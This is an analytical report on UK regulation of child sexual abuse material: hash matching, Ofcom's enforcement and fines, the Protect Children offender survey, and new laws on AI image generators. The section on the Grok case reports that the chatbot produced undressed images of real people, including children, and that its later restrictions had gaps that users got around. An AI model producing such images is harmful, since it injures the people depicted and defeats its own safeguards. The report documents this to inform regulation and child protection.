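The law treats a realistic computer-made image like a photograph, so the IWF can list both, and the software compares them in the same way. Hash matching can't stop copies of an AI-generated image that spread before an analyst confirms it, but once it is on the list, every service with the updated list can block it. If a child's classmates make a fake nude of her, she can report it through Report Remove. If the IWF confirms that the picture is illegal, platforms can then stop further copies, even if it is only a few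 days old.

How much AI-generated material hash matching can catch depends on how often people reshare the same images. Hash matching works well against a set of images that circulates for years, but hardly at all against images that their maker shows to a few people and then replaces. Classifiers are meant to fill that gap by estimating whether an unlisted image is likely to be CSAM, and Ofcom covers them in a separate measure.

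### The services that Ofcom added in November 2026

A hash protects people only on services that check for it. If ten sites use the list and an eleventh does not, the eleventh can keep hosting images the others block. This is the main argument for the extension, and it is a good one, because analysts have already done the difficult work of judging which images are illegal and don't have to repeat it when a service is added.

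In its November statement, *Online Safety* (2026), Ofcom says it is "making clear" that "regulated user-to-user pornographic services" should use hash matching. That wording suggests that their position had been uncertain, not that all of them had been exempt. The first Codes already covered very popular sites of this kind if they had rated their risk as medium or high. Smaller ones were covered only if they had a high risk and more than 700,000 UK users. Naming the whole category makes it harder for a site to avoid the measure by rating its own risk as low.

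One reason to single out pornography sites is that an abuse image stands out less among their many sexual images than it would on a recipe site, and visitors who came for lawful pornography may come across it by accident. Another reason is that moderators cannot use nudity as a warning sign, as they can on platforms that prohibit it. Matching against a list of confirmed images helps here because the software does not need to judge the age of anyone in the picture.

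Ofcom also has some evidence that offenders use these sites. A survey it commissioned found that people who seek out CSAM widely use mainstream social media, search engines and pornography platforms (Figueiredo, 2026, *Online platforms must improve CSAM protections, UK online safety regulator says*). Alongside the survey, a senior Ofcom official warned all three kinds of platform that they must improve their protections or face enforcement action.

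In the same package, Ofcom recommended that certain providers use hash matching to detect terrorism content. The government's press release wrongly described this recommendation as applying to "all other platforms".

### What offenders told Protect Children

Protect Children, a Finnish organisation that campaigns against sexual violence towards children, carried out the survey. Ofcom commissioned it because there was little research on how active offenders use online services, according to its summary of the results, *New research to support global efforts to tackle child sexual abuse* (2026). The researchers showed an anonymous questionnaire to people who had searched for CSAM on the dark web using known keywords. It was available in several languages, participants were unpaid, and the researchers received 20,592 responses. At the end, respondents saw links to services that help people stop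 offending, and more than 2,200 of them clicked through to one of these, ReDirection.

The finding most relevant to the extension is that some 63% of respondents said they preferred to look for CSAM on dark web platforms and 61% on open-web platforms. At least about 24% must therefore have named both. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications published results of inquiry into online child sexual abuse* mentions search engines and pornography sites among the open-web services they used. Many respondents also said they avoid platforms with age checks or strict sign-up rules and choose ones where they can stay anonymous.

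By the age of 18, 65% of respondents had seen pornography and 59% had seen CSAM. For 24%, the first encounter with CSAM was accidental. Of the respondents, 29% said they had viewed AI-generated CSAM and 10% said they had created it. They described the AI tools as easy to get, and some of the material as made to order or sold. About a third (34%) remembered seeing a warning message when they searched for CSAM, and 19% said a platform had sanctioned or banned them.

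The survey is not representative, despite its size. The respondents chose to take part, no one could check their answers, and people who admit to a crime in a questionnaire may differ from those who decline to answer. The researchers also reached them on the dark web, so they missed offenders who use only ordinary websites or messaging apps. The percentages therefore can't be applied to offenders in general, let alone to those in Britain.

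This last bias, however, strengthens Ofcom's case on open-web services. One would expect people recruited on the dark web to prefer it strongly, yet nearly as many of them named the open web. The share would be higher still among offenders who never use the dark web. The published percentages don't separate use of pornography sites from use of search engines, social media or file hosts. The survey is therefore good evidence for extending protection to ordinary websites, but weaker evidence for choosing pornography sites in particular.

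Ofcom published the survey about nine months after it opened its consultation on wider use of hash matching, so the survey is better understood as support for the policy than as its origin.

### Evidence on effect and cost

A third of respondents (33%) felt CSAM had become harder to find, particularly in the past five years, while 23% felt it had become easier and 44% saw no change. Those who found it harder cited site shutdowns, moderation, policing and paywalls. These answers are mildly encouraging, but they can't show how much hash matching contributed, because it is only one part of moderation and most of those five years came before the Codes. The survey may also understate the effect of such measures, because people who stopped searching when the material became hard to find never saw the questionnaire. Ofcom notes that the research did not assess any one country's rules.

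Ofcom's most concrete result is that two file-sharing services, 1fichier.com and gofile.io, agreed to introduce perceptual hash matching after enforcement action. Ofcom says both regularly appeared in its analysis as hosts of significant amounts of CSAM. The first Codes covered services of this kind regardless of size. The two services' agreement shows that the recommendation can change the behaviour of sites with a serious problem. Whether the amount of CSAM on them then fell is also important, and Ofcom could answer that by publishing figures from before and after hash matching was introduced.

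Hannah Swirsky, the IWF's head of policy, welcomed the extension and called hash matching "tried and trusted". That is a fair description of the technology, because large platforms have used it for well over a decade. The IWF supplies the hashes, so it is not a neutral judge, but it has more experience than almost anyone of what happens to an image after it is added to a hash list.

Even perfect hash matching would do little to prevent the original crime, because the abuse in an image has already happened by the time the image has a hash. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, told LBC that police data show an average of 100 child abuse image crimes a day across the UK, and that the images often result from grooming, coercion and exploitation. Matching can still spare victims from having strangers go on sharing the pictures, which survivors describe as a continuing harm.

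Ofcom's November announcement contains no cost estimate for the services it adds. The main reason to think they can afford hash matching is that the expensive parts already exist. The IWF's analysts have built the list, and since April 2025 small companies have been able to check uploads against it with Image Intercept, a code plug-in for their sites. The tool is free, and the Home Office helped fund its creation, The Independent reported.

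Even with free software, a company has to pay to connect the tool to its upload system, scan what it already stores, have someone review doubtful matches and answer complaints. These expenses are minor for a large pornography site but may not be for a forum run by two volunteers. When Ofcom consulted on its first Codes, several respondents said that smaller services would find the moderation measures particularly hard to carry out, and the trade body techUK was among those who thought them too prescriptive. Those comments were about moderation in general. Hash matching is easier to defend on cost than most moderation, because the comparison is automatic and needs human attention only when something matches.

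The IWF designed Image Intercept for what Ray-Hill called "well intentioned and responsible platforms" without the resources to protect themselves. It removes their best excuse for not checking uploads. But some sites host CSAM because their owners don't care or because it brings in visitors, and those owners won't start looking for it just because a plug-in is free. On those sites, the extension will be only as effective as Ofcom's enforcement.

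## Enforcement since March 2025 and the size of fines

Ofcom has been able to act against companies over illegal content since 17 March 2025, when the Act's safety duties took effect. Its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs that by October 2026 it had opened 41 investigations and closed more than half of them (LBC, *Tech firms have paid just two of 11 online safety fines*). Most of the fines by value concern children's access to pornography. Hardly any concern CSAM, although file-sharing sites that host such material were among Ofcom's first targets.

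### From an information request to a court order

The case of Im.ge, a file-sharing site, shows the usual enforcement steps and how long they can take. Ofcom's *Investigation into the provider of Im.ge and its compliance with duties* (2025) records most of the dates.

Ofcom generally starts by demanding information. On 1 April 2025 it sent a formal notice to Im.ge's provider and several others, giving them until 1 May to explain how they found and removed known abuse images and provide a record of their risk assessments. Companies must by law answer these notices, so ignoring one is a breach whatever the site contains. Im.ge's provider did not answer, and on 10 June Ofcom opened an investigation. Ofcom also began to examine whether the provider had assessed its risks properly and was protecting users from CSAM.

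If the evidence points to a breach, Ofcom sends the company a provisional decision and must consider its response before making a final decision. When Im.ge's provider received a provisional decision in October 2025, it had also failed to comply with a second request. In its final decision on 17 December, Ofcom fined the provider £20,000, ordered it to supply the information and set a penalty of £100 a day for continued refusal. The daily penalty was limited to 60 days, or £6,000 in total.

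Ofcom took longer to deal with the risk assessment. On 11 February 2026 it provisionally found that the provider had not carried out an adequate one. The provider then submitted an assessment dated 3 March, nearly a year after the legal deadline. Ofcom withdrew its provisional decision to take account of the new document, found the document inadequate too, and issued a revised decision on 29 July. By then it had still not announced even a provisional view on whether Im.ge was protecting its users from CSAM.

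Ofcom can also overrule a company that underrates its own risk, because section 134 of the Act lets it determine the result of an assessment itself. In the July decision, it proposes to treat Im.ge as if a proper assessment had found a high risk of CSAM images. Im.ge could then no longer avoid the recommendation to use hash matching by giving itself a lower rating.

As a last step, in the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, Ofcom can ask a court for "business disruption measures", which it described when announcing several new investigations in April (Ofcom, 2026). The court can order payment companies or advertisers to stop serving a site. It can also order internet providers to block the site in the UK, which Ofcom cannot do on its own authority.

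### How large a fine can be

The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of the company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Qualifying worldwide revenue is the figure from which Ofcom calculates the limit. If R is that revenue, the maximum is max(£18 million, 0.1 × R), which gives these results for three imaginary companies:

| Qualifying worldwide revenue | 10% of revenue | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of revenue |
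|---|---|---|---|
| £50 million | £5 million | £18 million | 36% |
| £180 million | £18 million | £18 million | 10% |
| £10 billion | £1 billion | £1 billion | 10% |

The two limits are equal for a company with revenue of £180 million. Below that, the maximum fine is the fixed £18 million, which is a larger share of revenue the smaller the company is. A company with revenue of less than £18 million could in theory be fined more than its annual revenue.

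Ofcom's fines have been far below these maximums. When it fined First Time Videos, a pornography company, £80,000, Ofcom said it takes a service's size and turnover into account so that the penalty is proportionate. Its largest fine, £1.35 million, is 7.5% of the £18 million that the law allows for a company of any size. Dawes called the £1.35 million fine a "punchy amount" for a business of that size, according to LBC's *Ofcom ‘chasing down’ unpaid social media fines*.

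To set a proportionate fine, Ofcom needs to know what a company earns, which is one reason it asks for revenue figures and penalises companies that withhold them. Ofcom's Oliver Griffiths told a House of Lords committee that it already has these figures for the big technology companies because it collected them to work out the fees they owe.

### What Ofcom has fined companies for

By 6 October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling over £7 million, according to a follow-up letter to the committee (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). On 30 November it fined four more providers (Ferguson, 2026, *Ofcom issues a further £875,000 of fines to four porn companies*). The table adds up the fines on these 15 providers, excluding any fine whose reason is unclear.

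| Reason | Total | Who paid or owes it |
|---|---|---|
| No effective age checks for pornography | £6.27 million | 11 pornography companies and 4chan |
| Ignoring an information request or answering late | £415,000 | 9 pornography companies, 4chan and Im.ge |
| Failing to prevent illegal suicide content | £950,000 | A suicide forum |
| Inadequate risk assessment or terms of service | £70,000 | 4chan |
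| Failing to protect users from CSAM | None | – |

The table leaves out daily penalties and a £55,000 fine on a "nudification" site.

The age-check fines vary widely. Ofcom fined AVS Group £1 million. Kick Online Entertainment, which runs an adult site, was due to pay £800,000, according to Biometric Update's *Ofcom fines Kick, threatens 4chan as OSA enforcement steadily dials up*. In September Ofcom (2026) fined another pornography provider £700,000. The November fines for missing age checks ranged from £50,000 to £400,000, according to Cybernews' *Ofcom hits porn sites with $1.1M in fines over age verification failures*. 4chan, an American message board, owes £540,000, of which £450,000 is for its lack of age checks. The rest is for an unanswered information request, a missing risk assessment and gaps in its terms of service, according to Ofcom's *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting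 children from online pornography*.

The only fine in the table that came out of Ofcom's work on CSAM is the £20,000 for Im.ge, about 0.25% of the total, and it was for not answering requests. The law also allows fines for failing to keep illegal content off a site. Ofcom's *Online Safety industry bulletin* (2026) records a £950,000 penalty against the suicide forum for this, though the content was of a different kind.

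The difference probably has more to do with how hard each breach is to prove. An investigator can open a pornography site and see whether it asks for proof of age. To show that a file host has failed to take proportionate measures against CSAM, Ofcom needs evidence, much of it held by the company, of how the host looks for the material, what it does when it finds some and what else it could reasonably do.

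Only two of the first 11 providers fined had paid by October, and their fines came to £135,000, less than 2% of the total. Ofcom's *Online Safety industry bulletin March 2026* (2026) reports that Itai Tech, the company behind the nudification site, had paid and had also blocked UK users. The other was probably First Time Videos, since its £80,000 fine exactly matches the remainder. Of the nine that had not paid, one was appealing and another still had time, because the Act gives companies at least 28 days to pay.

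Where a company has assets in Britain, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send in bailiffs. But most of the companies it has fined are abroad, so it may have to trace the owners, find their assets and persuade a foreign court to recognise a British judgment. Griffiths told the committee that some providers had set themselves up to avoid enforcement, for instance by incorporating in places where company registers require little information. Dawes accepted that Ofcom would never recover every fine.

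### The file-sharing programme

Ofcom opened its programme on file-sharing and file-storage services on the day the duties took effect. It had worked with police, the IWF, NCMEC and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection to identify the services most likely to host abuse images. It immediately wrote to warn those providers that formal information requests would follow. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by file-sharing and file-storage services* (2025) gives later updates.

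On 10 June 2025 Ofcom opened investigations into seven services: Im.ge, Krakenfiles, Nippybox, Nippydrive, Nippyshare, Nippyspace and Yolobit. It closed four of the cases in October, after Krakenfiles, Nippydrive, Nippyshare and Nippyspace had blocked UK users. It closed the Nippybox case in February 2026 and the Yolobit case in April, after both sites had gone offline in the UK and, as far as Ofcom knew, more widely. Only the Im.ge investigation remained open.

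Ofcom had concerns about 1Fichier and Gofile, but their providers were cooperative, so it gave them a short period to address them instead of opening an investigation. By October 2025 both services had deployed perceptual hash matching, and Ofcom took no further action.

Ofcom noticed Pixeldrain because two of the services under investigation were redirecting users to it. Ofcom found that Pixeldrain's provider was not doing enough against CSAM either. The provider then revised its risk assessment to reflect the dangers of file-sharing more accurately and introduced hash matching. In April 2026 Ofcom decided to take no further action against it.

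Of the ten services named in these updates, three adopted hash matching, six became unavailable in the UK and one was still under investigation. None of the nine closed cases led to a fine. Ofcom's decision not to punish companies that fix the problem is defensible, since a file host that starts checking uploads does more for the children in the pictures than one that spends a year contesting a penalty. But it also lets a provider with weak protections wait until Ofcom contacts it, then cooperate and avoid a fine.

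Ofcom has been less forgiving about missing age checks. It fined Youngtek Solutions £500,000 for operating without them for about two months in the summer of 2025, even though the company had since introduced them, and another £100,000 for answering an information request late. Fapello, a pornography site, blocked UK users in January 2026, but Ofcom still fined it £600,000 in July for lacking age checks in the months before the block. Blocking UK users therefore does not remove a company's liability for an earlier breach, although Ofcom chose not to pursue the file-sharing sites that blocked them.

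### Telegram, teen chat sites and Meta

In 2026 Ofcom turned to larger and better-known services. In January it opened an investigation into X over images made with the Grok chatbot. In March it began investigating the unnamed provider of two image boards. That investigation covers both CSAM and intimate images shared without consent.

Ofcom opened its investigation of Telegram on 21 April. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection had given it evidence that people were sharing CSAM on the app, and Ofcom had carried out its own assessment. Ofcom is investigating whether the company has met its duties on CSAM under section 10 of the Act (*Investigation into the provider of Telegram and its compliance with duties*, 2026). A finding against Telegram would be far more significant than anything in the file-sharing programme, because it would concern the systems of a major platform and Ofcom has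 not yet fined any company over CSAM under those duties.

On the same day, Ofcom opened investigations into Teen Chat and Chat Avenue over concerns about grooming. Both sites have open chatrooms, private messaging and media sharing. Ofcom had already spoken to both providers and remained dissatisfied with how they protected British children. Ofcom's *Investigation into the provider of Teen-Chat and its compliance with duties* (2026) covers the site's risk assessment and its duties on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into the provider of Chat-Avenue and its compliance with duties* (2026) also covers the site's assessments of whether children use it and what risks they face there. Ofcom is also checking whether children can come across pornography on Chat Avenue.

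Ofcom's case pages listed all three investigations as open in June 2026, and none of the three providers was among the 11 that Ofcom had fined by October.

Ofcom opened its first investigation into Meta under the Act on 6 October 2026, according to Fox's *Ofcom opens first investigation into Meta under Online Safety Act* (2026). The investigation concerns Instants, an Instagram feature launched in May that makes shared content disappear once someone has viewed it. Ofcom is examining whether Meta properly assessed the risks of illegal content and of harm to children before the launch, as the Act requires for any significant change. It has not accused Meta of hosting CSAM through the feature. Ofcom opened an earlier investigation into Meta in January 2026, over data about WhatsApp Business, under the Communications Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications opened investigation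 into Meta Platforms*.

The Meta case may be easier to decide than the Telegram one because it depends on whether Meta made a suitable assessment before May, and Ofcom can ask for the document. The 10% limit would also matter in this case, and Meta would find it much harder than an anonymous file host to leave a British fine unpaid.

### Whether the threat of fines changes conduct

Ofcom mainly defends its record by saying that companies have changed their behaviour, even if they have not paid their fines. In late October Dawes said that nine of the 11 fined companies had introduced the protections Ofcom wanted or left the UK. Four had introduced them, four had left and one had done both. Earlier that month she had told MPs that three of the 11 were still available without having dealt with the risks.

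The dates suggest that opening a case often matters more than the fine at the end. Yolobit went offline around 15 June 2025, five days after Ofcom opened its investigation. Youngtek introduced age checks about eight months before Ofcom fined it. Some companies acted without a formal case. *UK children protected from more high-risk sites* (Ofcom, 2026) reports that several sites devoted to content harmful to children blocked the UK or added age checks after Ofcom's supervision staff contacted them.

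This is good evidence that pressure from Ofcom works on many companies, but weaker evidence that they respond because they fear a fine. A provider abroad may know that Ofcom will struggle to collect a fine but still not want to lose its payment company or have its site blocked. A small site with few British visitors may decide that leaving the UK is easier than answering Ofcom's letters. Yolobit and Nippybox also disappeared outside the UK, so they may have closed for reasons unrelated to Ofcom.

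Ofcom's figures count both adopting detection tools and leaving the UK as successes, but the two have different effects. By checking uploads against a list of known images, 1Fichier can stop copies from reaching people in any country. Krakenfiles blocks British internet addresses, but the files can stay on its site, where people abroad can still download them, including pictures of British children. So can anyone in Britain who uses a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be in another country. Ofcom says it will check that sites blocking UK users do not encourage them to get around the block, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom issues update on Online Safety Act investigations* (2025).

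Blocking still has some value. It makes accidental encounters less likely, and the Act is meant to protect people in the UK, so Ofcom has no mandate to remove material from a foreign site for users elsewhere. But in six of the nine resolved file-sharing cases, blocking reduced access from the UK without necessarily removing any images.

Users can also move elsewhere, as the redirection to Pixeldrain shows for file-sharing, though in that case Ofcom noticed and followed. Pornhub makes a similar argument about age checks. It told Parliament that sites without proper checks held seven of the top ten search results for "free porn" as of June 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Ofcom fines geoblocked porn site, signaling tougher age assurance enforcement*. Pornhub's owner says the site's traffic has fallen 77% since the law took effect, so it has an interest in making this argument. Ofcom responds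 that all ten of Britain's most popular pornography sites now comply, along with most of the top 100.

Some services do not comply. The suicide forum blocked UK users, but the charity Samaritans found that people in the UK could still reach it through a mirror site, a copy under a different domain name. Ofcom confirmed this and told the forum's provider that it was prepared to go to court. 4chan has been openly hostile to the British law, and the fines have had little visible effect on the site.

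In his letter to the Lords committee, Griffiths proposed changing three rules that limit Ofcom's power over such sites. At present, Ofcom can start the court process only while a breach is continuing, so a site that blocks the UK avoids an order and can come back later. Ofcom also cannot have a site blocked just because its owner has not paid a fine, and it needs almost as much evidence for an interim order as for a full one. Griffiths also proposed letting a single order cover new mirror sites. Even with these changes, he wrote, a court-led process could not be especially fast, so Parliament might consider letting Ofcom give urgent instructions itself, within limits.

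Critics have long called Ofcom too slow and too lenient. Ofcom research found no substantial change in the share of children who saw harmful content in the nine months after new protections began in July 2025, according to UA.News' *Ofcom не зафіксував зменшення частки дітей, що бачать шкідливий контент*, a Ukrainian summary of a Guardian report. The NSPCC responded that children still come across harmful material alarmingly often. Ofcom replied that the industry had gone unregulated for more than 20 years and that companies that break the rules would face enforcement. The research looked at pornography, violence and similar content, so it cannot show whether there is less CSAM.

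On CSAM, the complaint that Ofcom is slow is fair in the case of Im.ge, where almost 16 months passed between the first information request and the revised provisional decision. Ofcom spent part of that time giving the company a hearing, which the Act and a fair process both require. But the company also gained more than five months by submitting a risk assessment that was late and, in Ofcom's provisional view, inadequate, because Ofcom then had to restart that part of the case. The three services that adopted hash matching did so without a formal investigation, so Ofcom has been quickest with companies willing to cooperate.

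When Ofcom announced the new measures in November 2026, Griffiths said the industry had made progress on child sexual abuse but that Ofcom was "not satisfied that enough is being done", CNA reported.

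## The Grok case and the 2026 laws on AI image generators

Ofcom's best-known case about AI-generated images is the investigation it opened in January 2026 into X, Elon Musk's social network. The case concerns Grok, a chatbot from Musk's AI company xAI, which has since become SpaceXAI. Grok has an account on X and is also available as a separate app. The Online Safety Act gave Ofcom power over illegal images on X but almost none over the same images in the app.

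### How the case began

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok a photograph of a real person and have it produce an image of them undressed. Some of these people were children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that at least 23,000 CSAM images appeared on X in this way. That is nearly three times the number of AI-generated images and videos that the IWF confirmed in all of 2025, so it is probably an estimate rather than a count of individually checked images. Ofcom says only that the images "may amount to criminal offences".

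The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, and 81% of those images showed people who appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly (2026). The study shows how common such pictures had become, but not how many were illegal. A fake picture of an adult in a bikini is not CSAM and may not count as an intimate image either.

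Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened its investigation a week later. On 14 January Musk said that Grok would refuse to produce "anything illegal", and he blamed any exceptions on "adversarial hacking". By the next morning X had announced that Grok would no longer put real people in revealing clothing. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) noted reports that this fix had gaps. It apparently covered Grok's public posts but not the Grok assistant inside X, and on 15 January people in Britain, France and Belgium could still generate pictures of real people in swimwear.

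The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January. On 3 February the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law in Britain, began investigating whether X and xAI had processed personal data lawfully and built in enough safeguards.

### What Ofcom is investigating

Ofcom is examining X's systems rather than ruling on individual pictures. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) covers X's risk assessment, its measures against CSAM and intimate images shared without consent, and its handling of users' reports and complaints.

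The risk assessment may be the weakest part of X's defence. According to Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026), Ofcom is checking whether X assessed the risk of illegal content before it introduced or changed Grok. X has published three annual risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, and Vergnolle found that none of them treated Grok as a risk. In one, X classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". X's British assessment is a separate document and may be better, but if it also leaves out Grok, X will find it hard to argue that it is "suitable and sufficient".

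Ofcom sent X its first legally binding information requests in the week after it opened the case. It also ran its own tests. Digital Policy Alert records that on 17 February Ofcom announced a "behavioural audit" of X and Grok, in which its researchers would use accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. This gives Ofcom some evidence that does not depend on what X tells it.

On 14 October Ofcom (2026) narrowed the investigation by setting aside the part about protecting children from harmful content. It had discovered that accounts without a verified age could see pornography that X had placed behind age checks, but only under specific conditions. The problem had little to do with Grok, and X had fixed it. Ofcom made no findings on this part of the case and may return to it.

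Ofcom treated X more leniently than Youngtek, which it fined for having lacked age checks in the past. Unlike Youngtek, X did have checks, though they sometimes failed. Narrowing the case should also help Ofcom reach a decision sooner on CSAM and intimate images, which were the reason it opened the case.

Ofcom now has to decide whether the evidence justifies a provisional decision against X. In October, nine months into the case, it had not reached that stage and said it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

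### Which AI-generated images the Act covered

In January 2026 the Act already applied when a user of a social network asked its built-in chatbot for an illegal image and then posted the result. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* treats AI-generated content that users share on a user-to-user service as user-generated content, so the network has the same duties as it would for a photograph.

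The position is less clear if the chatbot posts the image itself, as Grok's account did when it replied to users in public. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* points out that what a provider publishes through its own accounts is not user-generated content, whether a person or a chatbot runs the account, so X could argue that Grok's replies fall outside its duties on illegal content. But the Act's definition of user-generated content includes content that a user makes with an automated tool, and Grok altered these photographs on users' instructions, so Ofcom could reasonably disagree. X's argument hardly helps it once somebody reposts the image.

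The main gap in the Act was that its duties on illegal content did not apply if a person made the same image with a stand-alone chatbot and nobody else saw it. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that these duties cover AI output only if users can share it with each other or come across it through a search. An image that a chatbot creates for one user without searching the internet meets neither condition, so Ofcom said that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the stand-alone Grok service.

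A different part of the Act covers pornographic output, even if only one person sees it. A service that publishes pornography, including pornography that its chatbot generates, must use highly effective age checks to keep children from seeing it. Ofcom fined a nudification site for lacking such checks, and in January it opened a case against Novi, the company behind the AI service Joi.com. But age checks don't protect the person in the picture, because a nudification site that verified every visitor's age could meet this duty and still let adults make fake nudes of anyone.

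How the law applied therefore depended on where an image appeared and who could see it, even if the same model produced it in each case. This distinction made sense for a law about what people encounter online, but it was poorly suited to a technology that can harm someone as soon as a user creates an image.

Ofcom still obtained changes to the stand-alone Grok service. In January xAI blocked users from generating or viewing images of real people in revealing clothing. By October, after further pressure from Ofcom, SpaceXAI had also stopped people with UK internet addresses from using Grok's image tools for pornography and from having sexually explicit conversations with companion chatbots such as "Ani". Ofcom can do little to enforce the restriction on images of real people, because its powers over the stand-alone service mainly concern pornography. The restrictions on sexualised images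 also may not have worked well. *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) says *Reuters* found that Grok went on producing such images even when users said the people in them had not consented.

### New offences for the makers of image generators

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April. The government had introduced it as a Bill in 2025, well before the Grok case, and added the power over chatbots while the Bill was in Parliament. The provisions most relevant to AI-generated images and online abuse take effect at different times.

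| Provision | Maximum prison term | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool made to produce CSAM | 5 years | None set as of August 2026 |
| Offence of running or moderating an online service in order to facilitate child sexual abuse | 10 years | None set as of August 2026 |
| Offence of making or supplying a nudification tool | 3 years | 29 June 2026 |
| Duty to take down reported intimate images within 48 hours | – | 29 June 2026 |
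| Power to extend the Online Safety Act to illegal AI-generated content | – | 29 April 2026 |

Under the Act's commencement rules, ministers choose the day a provision takes effect unless the Act says otherwise. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own versions of the offence on CSAM tools, and their governments decide when those take effect.

The offence on CSAM tools applies to anything "made or adapted for use for creating" such images, including programs, data and online services. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, it also covers tools for making prohibited images such as cartoons. A person who possesses such a tool commits the offence even if they never make an image with it. The images were already illegal, but there was no specific offence for tools designed to make them.

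The words "made or adapted" leave out most general image generators. A company that builds a model for ordinary pictures has not made it for the purpose of producing CSAM, even if some users misuse it. Someone who modifies that model to produce CSAM has adapted it and would commit the offence. A website that unknowingly stores such a tool for a user has a defence, provided it removes the tool promptly once it finds out. Sites where people share AI models will therefore have a strong reason to act on reports.

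Developers who test whether their own models can produce CSAM face a different legal problem, because they make an illegal image if the model produces one. The defences to the new offence cover crime prevention, the intelligence services and Ofcom's work, but not a company's routine safety tests. The government announced in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) that it would use the Bill to let authorised AI developers and child protection organisations test models for this risk. The exception is sensible because developers who cannot test a safeguard may learn that it has failed only after someone has misused the model. But an independent researcher who ran the same test without the government's authorisation could still be prosecuted.

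The ban on nudification tools is wider in one respect, because the prosecution does not have to show what the maker intended. It only has to show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the maker created or supplied the tool to produce fake intimate images. Makers have a defence if they can prove they took "all reasonable steps" to stop people from using the tool on anyone who had not consented. The maker of an app advertised as able to undress the person in any photograph could hardly rely on this defence.

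It is uncertain whether the ban would apply to a chatbot like Grok, which can do many things besides altering photographs. The offence took effect too late to cover what happened in January, but it gives companies that offer general image tools a reason to install good filters and keep records of how they work. Users can also be liable. Since 6 February it has been a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without their consent or to ask for one, so a person who asks a chatbot for such an image may commit an offence even if nobody shares the result.

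Both bans on tools apply to British citizens and companies when they act abroad. Since 29 June a company has also been liable for crimes that its senior managers commit within their authority. Foreign developers without staff or assets in Britain will be much harder to prosecute, and Ofcom has the same difficulty collecting fines. Cooperation with other countries may help, and the EU's ban on nudification tools took effect in the first week of December 2026.

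### A power to rewrite the Act

None of these offences requires the maker of a stand-alone chatbot to assess the risk of CSAM or design its service to prevent it. The government dealt with this gap by giving ministers a power, in section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, to amend "any provision" of the Online Safety Act. They can use it to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit the most serious offences that the Online Safety Act covers.

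An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate content with AI, even if little of its content is AI-generated. Ministers could require such a service to do what social networks already do, including assessing risks, preventing illegal content and reporting CSEA to the authorities. They could also give Ofcom the power to investigate and fine its provider. They may treat different kinds of service differently or exempt some. Their power also covers the Act's rules on automated tools and bots, so they could decide whether a chatbot's own posts count in future cases.

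Lawyers call this a Henry VIII power because it lets ministers alter an Act of Parliament without passing another one. Critics object that Parliament spent years deciding which services the Online Safety Act should cover and what they should do, and a minister can now change much of that through regulations. Parliament has to approve the draft regulations but cannot amend them. Members who supported a draft's protections for children but thought it protected lawful speech too little would have to accept it unchanged or reject it entirely.

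The government's case for the power was mainly about speed. The law firm Lewis Silkin reported that the government had promised on 16 February to close the gap quickly, and taking a power let it legislate before settling the details. The government also preferred to extend the existing system rather than create another crime. On 18 March the House of Lords approved amendments that would have made it an offence to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, but RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) explained that the government favoured regulation by Ofcom.

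Ministers can use the power only to deal with illegal content and serious offences, so they could not use it to restrict lawful chatbot answers that they disliked. They cannot change the Act's definition of harm. If they regulate services based abroad, they must apply the same kind of test for a link with the UK that social networks face. These limits address much of the worry about what ministers could regulate, but not the complaint that Parliament cannot amend the details.

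Speed also justifies such a power only if ministers use it. The Act requires them to report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026, unless they lay draft regulations before then. Eight in ten British children already use chatbots, according to research Ofcom published in November.

### Faster rules for intimate images

Ofcom moved more quickly on intimate images shared without consent, many of which AI tools now produce. In May it decided to recommend that services use hash matching to detect these images, both real photographs and explicit deepfakes, and the recommendation was in force by 30 September. By late November, according to Ofcom, several services had introduced the technology, including xHamster, one of Britain's most popular pornography sites.

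The 48-hour rule is meant to speed up removal after a victim has found an image. The limit is already law under section 10 of the Online Safety Act, and Ofcom's consultation covers only the measures in the Codes for meeting it. A service must remove a reported image, along with any copies it identifies, as soon as reasonably practicable and within 48 hours. It must also offer a faster complaints process to people who have reported an image.

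The person in the image, or someone acting for them, has to make the report, so the deadline does not help victims who do not know the image exists. It also does not apply if the provider decides that the image is not intimate or that the wrong person reported it. This exception protects lawful content from false reports, but a victim whose report is rejected has to appeal first to the company that rejected it.

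The rule can also help children, because the offence of sharing an intimate image without consent applies whatever the victim's age. Services already had to take CSAM down "swiftly" once they knew of it, but the Act sets no deadline in hours for doing so. A teenager who finds a fake nude of herself on a social network can now point to a fixed deadline.

### What the November measures ask of image generators

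A social network with a built-in image generator is a user-to-user service, so each of Ofcom's November measures on CSAM applies to it if it meets the criteria for that measure. It should use hash matching to check images against lists of known CSAM, and ban users who generate or share it. Ofcom also recommends that certain services look for unknown CSAM images, which matters more for a network like this because hash matching cannot recognise a newly generated image.

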